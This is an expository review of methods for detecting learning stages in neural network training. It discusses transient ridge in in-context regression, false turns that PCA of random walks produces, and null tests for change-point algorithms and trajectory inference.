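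The learning rate rose steadily for the first 50,000 steps, and every transient turn happened during that period. At the turn for 128 tasks, the rate was only 29% of its maximum. A different schedule would probably move the turns, even with the same network and tasks.

The team repeated the analysis with three smaller networks and found similar curves, which is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one network size. These repeats can't establish how much the timing of the turn varies by chance, but repeating the runs with different initial weights would.

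### Loss against complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain transient ridge as a trade-off between loss and complexity, which they measure with the local learning coefficient (LLC). They borrow the idea from the free-energy formula, which favours simple solutions when data are scarce and more accurate ones when data are plentiful.

With a short list, dMMSE should have both a lower loss and a lower LLC than ridge, so training should not approach ridge. With a longer list, dMMSE still has the lower loss but becomes more complex, so the network should approach ridge first and dMMSE later. With a very long list, the difference in loss is so small that the network may not leave ridge before training ends.

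The loss gap did shrink as the lists got longer. For short lists, the estimated LLC of the fully trained networks also increased with list length, and it rose above that of the ridge network at about the length where transience began. The explanation is therefore roughly correct about the onset.

However, the estimated LLC stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, while transient ridge still occurred with up to 128. The team suggests that the networks may have learned dMMSE incompletely. The argument also depends on estimates from the end of the runs with short lists, where the sampler had not fully settled. More sampling there would be a useful check.

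Tracking the LLC during training partly tests whether it can detect stages. For some of the shorter lists that produced transient ridge, the estimate rose sharply near the turning point, as the explanation predicts. For longer lists, the rise was weak or absent, although the loss on new tasks clearly changed direction. A general fall in the LLC at about the same time may have hidden the rise. Hoogland and colleagues saw a similar fall when many of their network's internal weights collapsed. A detector that relied on the LLC could miss a change that is obvious in the network's behaviour.

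Carroll and colleagues list several other limits. They don't know how closely the networks match either predictor on all inputs, or whether the solutions at the end of training are the ones that guided it. They also ignore smaller terms in the free-energy formula, and they have no theory that connects the Bayesian trade-off to gradient descent.

The threshold is a particular problem for the Bayesian argument, which predicts that every network will eventually leave ridge. Networks that stay at ridge may be too small to store a long list, or may need more training. They may also lose the ability to change once their weights collapse. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which somewhat supports the idea that size matters.

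### Rival explanations

Several other explanations also centre on simplicity. Panwar and colleagues suggested that networks might prefer simple solutions, which would explain why ridge appears but not why it later fades.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose a model closer to that of Carroll's team. They treat the network as a weighted average of a generalising predictor, such as ridge, and a memorising one, such as dMMSE. The weights change during training and depend on how well each predictor fits the data and how complex it is. With three fitted parameters, the model predicts transformers' outputs almost perfectly in three settings, including linear regression.

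This description is more exact than the free-energy argument, and joint trajectory data could test it further. A weighted average of two sets of predictions lies on the straight line between them, so if the model is right, checkpoints moving from ridge to dMMSE should stay close to that line in all 8,192 dimensions. The two-dimensional plot can't show whether they do, because a path that looks straight in the plot can bend in other dimensions.

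The model also predicts that the time needed to switch from generalising to memorising grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. The exponent of 0.47 that Raventós and colleagues found describes when the network starts to move away from ridge. The two results are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because the network can start early and still take a long time to reach dMMSE. A tester who wants a single boundary between the two solutions would have to choose either the start of the move away from ridge or the arrival at dMMSE.

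*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) explains transience by competition between circuits inside the network. The transformers were trained on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state. While the network was generalising, its second attention layer looked up what had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. After the network had memorised the chains, the same layer spread its attention widely over the sequence. The regression experiments lack this kind of direct evidence that one mechanism replaced another.

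They also propose that transience stops because, beyond a certain number of chains, the network can't store and retrieve them reliably, so it keeps generalising. Below that limit, the generalising period lasted longer as the number of chains approached it, roughly in proportion to 1/(limit − number of chains)². The period would be 25 times as long at 90% of the limit as at 50%. If regression follows a similar rule, a network just below its threshold could look permanently settled on ridge in any run of practical length.

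Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that ridge is only an unfinished version of dMMSE. They analysed kernel machines, which learn weights for a fixed set of features but can't develop new ones. With more data, these models learn terms of increasing degree. They first learn the average task, then terms that multiply an earlier *x* and *y* by the new *x*. Together these approximate ridge. The remaining terms of dMMSE depend on how the listed tasks differ from a Gaussian, and learning them makes the model worse on new tasks.

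On this view, a network near the ridge solution is underfitting the training data. Raventós and colleagues had argued that underfitting alone could not explain their threshold, because training four times longer did not move it. That is evidence against slight undertraining, but it doesn't rule out that much longer training would move the threshold.

Turnbull and Simon tested their idea on 12-layer transformers, keeping the list at 256 tasks but changing its fourth cumulant, a statistic that is zero for a Gaussian. Networks trained on an ordinary list approached ridge and then started to memorise. Reducing the cumulant to 30% of its usual size delayed memorisation, and with a cumulant of zero the network stayed near ridge throughout training. The length of the list therefore can't alone determine when a network leaves ridge. This result could still be consistent with the trade-off between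 loss and complexity if dMMSE is harder to represent for such a list, but Carroll's team did not test that.

The disagreement affects what a stage boundary would mean in these runs. If a memorising circuit replaces a generalising one, a detector could look for that replacement inside the network. If ridge is an early part of dMMSE, the turn in the loss on new tasks may only mark the point where further learning starts to hurt performance on them, without a separate event causing it. Joint trajectory PCA can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict a path that passes near ridge on its way to dMMSE.

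## False stages: random walks, unrelated cells and change-point algorithms

PCA can produce a turn like the one in Carroll and colleagues' curves from data with no stages. Trajectory inference and change-point algorithms can make similar mistakes.

### Why a random walk seems to turn

In a random walk, each step goes in a random direction, independent of the earlier steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to such a walk when the walk has far more dimensions than steps. This is often the case when researchers apply PCA to a network's parameters.

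With so many dimensions, any two random steps are almost exactly at right angles. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two points on the walk is then the sum of the squared step lengths between them. If every step has length 1, the points at steps 100 and 500 are about √400, or 20, apart in almost every walk. The directions are random but the distances are not, so PCA produces the same curves each time. After *t* of *n* steps, the walk's position along the *k*th component is proportional to cos(π*kt*/*n*), and the component's share of the variance is

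$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

| Component | Share of variance | Running total | Movement along the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 60.8% | From one end to the other |
| 2 | 15.2% | 76.0% | Out and back, with one turn |
| 3 | 6.8% | 82.7% | Two turns |
| 4 | 3.8% | 86.5% | Three turns |

Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, a plot of the second component against the first is a parabola that turns exactly halfway through the walk. Someone who saw this curve for a training run might conclude that the network approached one solution and then left it for another.

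The result holds for almost any kind of random step, as long as the steps average zero and vary in many more directions than there are steps. If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component follows the drift and the others behave as before.

Economists have a similar problem with data that wander over time. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2020) shows that a few components can absorb nearly all the variation in such data even if the series have no common causes. The standard criteria for choosing the number of components offer little protection, because they also indicate a few real factors.

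The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* describes a mistake of this kind with SGLD, the sampler behind many LLC estimates. Two researchers plotted a sampler's path along its top two principal components and saw a strange, regular curve. They decided the sampler must be drifting in some hidden direction, although every other check showed it was stable. One of them later ran PCA on a random walk and realised that random walks could produce similar pictures.

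A network can learn a great deal and still produce PCA curves like those of a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, to a validation accuracy of 71%, and its curves from the middle of training strongly resembled a random walk's. A commenter on the blog post adds that in systems with real stages, the turn in the second component tends to fall at the midpoint of development, though the commenter had only partly proved this.

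### Simulated walks as a control

Researchers can compare the real run with random walks of the same length and step size:

1. Measure the distance between each checkpoint and the next.
2. Simulate a few hundred walks with the same step lengths in the same order, but in random directions.
3. Run the same PCA on each walk, and record the variance shares and the position of the turn.
4. Check whether the real run falls outside the range of the simulated ones.

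The order of the step lengths affects where the false turn appears. If the steps in the first half of a walk are twice as long as those in the second half, the second component turns after about 36% of the run instead of 50%. A learning-rate schedule could therefore move the turn without any change in what the network is learning.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tried a version of this control. They trained a linear regression model, found that its steps shrank exponentially, and simulated a random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate. They compared the two sets of curves only by eye and found them very similar.

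Another commenter on the blog post suggests a permutation test, which compares the real data with shuffled copies. Shuffling each coordinate separately would make this test far too easy to pass, because neighbouring checkpoints would no longer be close together. With 1,000 shuffled checkpoints in far more than 1,000 dimensions, each component would explain about 0.1% of the variance. A random walk, whose first component explains 61%, would look highly structured by comparison.

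The control also has to match how the runs are combined. In a joint trajectory PCA of 24 independent walks from the same starting point, each leading component would explain only about 3.5% of the variance and would have no turning point. But real training runs often share initial weights and data, so the simulated walks should also share some of their steps.

### Blood cells that do not turn into one another

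Fang and colleagues ran their null test of trajectory inference on simulated cells, and *Exploratory trajectory inference reveals convergent lineages for CD8 T cells* describes a test on real cells. The paper's method uses RNA velocity to estimate how likely a cell is to move from one state to another. It then simulates many chains of these moves and groups similar chains into lineages.

As a negative control, the team ran the method on peripheral blood mononuclear cells, a mixture of immune cells that do not develop into one another. The method still returned trajectories.

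There were two warning signs. The method could not identify clear start and end points, and most cells could have been either to some extent. It normally extends its chains until the distribution of cells settles, but the distribution never settled, even with a tolerance ten times looser than the default. The team advises users to check for both signs before interpreting a trajectory.

This advice is sensible, but the same signs can appear when a path does exist. The team also ran the method on its developing T cells using only the similarity between cells, without RNA velocity. Again the end points were spread across the data and the chain length did not settle. In a cycle simulated with dyngen, the end points were spread around the whole circle, and the method reported three lineages instead of one. The signs therefore indicate that the method's output is unreliable, but they cannot by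 themselves show that the cells have no path.

A single dataset also can't provide an error rate. To be 95% confident that the warning signs miss fewer than 5% of null cases, the team would have to test 59 null datasets and see the signs in every one. Published null tests of trajectory inference seem rare, although mixtures of unrelated cells are easy to obtain.

Tests with unrelated cells should keep the distinct cell types. Shuffling each gene's values among the cells would remove the path, but it would also remove the clusters, and a method might classify the result as noise. Clusters with no real transitions between them are a harder test and better represent the mistake a biologist might make.

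### How the penalty sets the number of boundaries

Many change-point algorithms divide a series into segments and treat each segment as noise around a constant level. They choose the boundaries that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{segments}}\;\sum_{t}\left(y_t-\bar y_{\text{segment}}\right)^2 + \text{penalty}\times\text{number of boundaries}$$

Each new boundary improves the fit but adds a penalty. PELT finds the exact minimum of fit error plus penalties, and saves time by discarding boundaries that can't be in the best solution. Binary segmentation approximates this by making the best single cut, then doing the same to each piece.

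Suppose a metric rises steadily from 0 to 7 over eight checkpoints. With no boundaries, the sum of squares is 42. One boundary in the middle reduces it to 10, so the algorithm adds that boundary only if the penalty is below 32. Two boundaries reduce the sum to 4.5, three reduce it to 2, and seven reduce it to zero. The table compares this series with one that jumps from 0 to 7 halfway through.

| Penalty | Boundaries in the steady rise | Boundaries in the single jump |
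|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 1 |

The steady rise has no stages, but the algorithm finds anywhere from zero to seven boundaries in it, depending on the penalty. In the jump, it finds exactly one boundary at any penalty below 98. Running the algorithm at many penalties is a useful check, because a boundary that appears across a wide range of penalties is better evidence of a sudden change.

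Random walks are a difficult null case for these algorithms because they don't return to a constant level. A common rule sets the penalty for each boundary at 2 ln *n* times the noise variance. For a one-dimensional walk with 1,000 checkpoints, the penalty is 13.8 times the variance of one step if that variance is used as the noise variance. With evenly spaced boundaries, the expected sum of squared error and penalties is lowest when there is a boundary about every nine checkpoints, which gives about 110 false boundaries in the run.

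### Change points in language-model checkpoints

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small language model on 100 million words. They tested its grammar at successive checkpoints with BLiMP, which has 67 categories of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. They measured how much more predictable the grammatical sentences were to the model and looked for the step at which this gap changed.

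They used two detectors. One, based on a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) method, selects the checkpoint where the average gap before it differs most from the average gap after it. The other, from the software library ruptures, uses penalised segmentation with a more general measure of fit. The two often gave different results. For the category that tests causative verbs, CUSUM placed the change at step 30,000 and ruptures at step 8,200.

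Nobody knows the true step for any category, so the disagreement can't show which detector is right. Manna and colleagues chose CUSUM as their main method because it separated their categories of learning more clearly. But they had defined those categories by the sign of the same gap early and late in training. A detector that follows the gap would probably separate them whether or not it found the right steps.

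This version of CUSUM always returns a change point, even in pure noise. It also favours the ends of the series, where one of the two averages comes from very few checkpoints. With 40 checkpoints of pure noise, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages is 2.3 times as large for a cut after the second checkpoint as for a cut in the middle. Manna and colleagues excluded some checkpoints at each end, which reduces this bias. For 15 of the 23 categories in which the model still preferred the wrong sentences late in training, CUSUM placed the change at step 350 or 1,250. The model may have changed that early, but running CUSUM on random walks with the same checkpoint spacing would show how often it picks such early steps by chance.

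*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) uses an index of how abruptly linguistic information becomes available from one layer of a network to the next. Before collecting the data, Rahbar predicted that the index would jump when induction heads form. These attention heads help a model continue repeated patterns. Earlier work put their formation at about step 2,000, which gave Rahbar a partial reference for the timing of the predicted jump.

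Rahbar applied PELT to 19 checkpoints from each of two Pythia language models. PELT detected a boundary in the 410-million-parameter model at step 256, where the average index rose from 40 to 66. It detected none in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, although the index reached about 291 early in training and was close to zero by step 4,000. Rahbar interprets step 256 as an earlier phase of learning and calls the prediction partly confirmed, but neither model had a boundary at the predicted step.

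Step 256 is the tenth of the 19 checkpoints, which puts it in the middle. As the example with eight checkpoints shows, a steady rise also gets its first boundary in the middle. The boundary at step 256 may still be real, but the result needs a comparison with a gradual rise at the same checkpoints.

Rahbar ran a null test on the index but not on the detector. Shuffling the labels in the language tasks cut the average index from 113 to 12, which is good evidence that the index usually depends on real linguistic information. Calculating the index with shuffled labels at every checkpoint and running PELT on that series would test the boundary.

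### A spectral signal before grokking

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, looks for transitions in the parameter updates. The method calculates the singular values of a moving window of roughly 10 to 30 recent updates, which measure how strongly the updates point in shared directions. It then finds the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values and tracks how the gap between them opens and closes.

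The reference event is grokking, which researchers can detect from the network's performance on new examples without using the singular values. Xu reports that the gap changed before grokking in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) and in 1 of 24 runs without it. This study has the best ground truth of the three because it has an independently measured event to predict and a set of comparison runs.

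But weight decay is part of every update, so it could alter the singular values whether or not the network groks. A stronger null case would keep the weight decay but train the network on random labels, which leave no rule to discover. If the gap changed in the same way with random labels, the change would not be specific to grokking.

Some pair of neighbouring singular values always has the largest ratio, even when that ratio is not meaningful. If the updates are all at right angles, as in a high-dimensional random walk, the singular values are the lengths of the updates. For the language model GPT-2, Xu gives a typical largest ratio of about 1.12. A window of unrelated updates would produce the same ratio if one update were 12% longer than the next longest. Random walks with the real step lengths would therefore be a useful control too.

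### A true jump and a fast change

A real boundary between stages can be a smooth change rather than a discontinuity. Mode strengths in a two-layer linear network follow a smooth curve during training, but the rise looks like a jump if it all happens between two checkpoints. Saving more checkpoints would reveal the curve.

Rahbar's index has the same difficulty across layers. Its formula gives the width of a transition as 4.39 divided by the index. If the layers are numbered consecutively, as in Rahbar's definition, the rise from 40 to 66 means the width shrank from 0.11 to 0.07 of a layer. Measurements taken once per layer can hardly distinguish these widths from each other or from a true step. Rahbar fits both a smooth curve and a step function, and treats the result as undecided unless the step fits clearly better.

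Catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics, offers a stricter definition. A system has a true jump if its stable state changes abruptly while some outside condition changes smoothly. The standard example is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a + bx - x^3$$

Here *x* is the state, *a* is the condition that the tester changes, and *b* determines whether there is a jump. If *b* = 0, the stable state is the cube root of *a*. It changes quickly near *a* = 0 but never jumps, and it follows the same path whether *a* rises or falls.

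If *b* = 3, *x* stays at or below −1 as *a* rises, until *a* passes 2. Then *x* jumps from −1 to 2. When *a* falls again, *x* doesn't jump back until *a* passes −2, when it drops from 1 to −2.

This difference between the two directions, known as hysteresis, is one sign of a true jump. Two others are that the states form two separate clusters with few in between, and that the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches the jump. In 1996, Raijmakers, van Koten and Molenaar studied a network that learned to predict which way a balance scale would tip, which others had proposed as a model of stages in children's thinking. They applied tests from catastrophe theory and found no evidence of stage transitions.

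Because training can't be run backwards, a tester can instead raise and lower something else, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights. The three-layer linear networks that Ladewig and colleagues studied should show hysteresis, because a network can remain stuck at zero after a better solution appears. The tester has to change the penalty slowly, because a network that doesn't have time to settle will lag in both directions even without a true jump. Repeating the test at half the speed would help distinguish the two, because ordinary lag should shrink while true hysteresis remains.

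### One sharp total from many gradual changes

A sharp rise in overall performance can also come from many skills that improve gradually. Suppose a network must get all 20 parts of a task right, and errors in different parts are independent. If each part is correct with probability *p*, the whole answer is correct with probability *p*²⁰.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy on each part | Accuracy on the whole task |
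|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 70% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 85% | 3.9% |
| 6 | 90% | 12% |
| 7 | 95% | 36% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

Every skill improves by five percentage points per checkpoint. If a segmentation algorithm has to place one boundary, it will put it between the last two checkpoints for the whole-task scores, and between checkpoints 4 and 5 for the individual skills. Both boundaries come from the same steady improvement, so neither marks a change in how the network learns.
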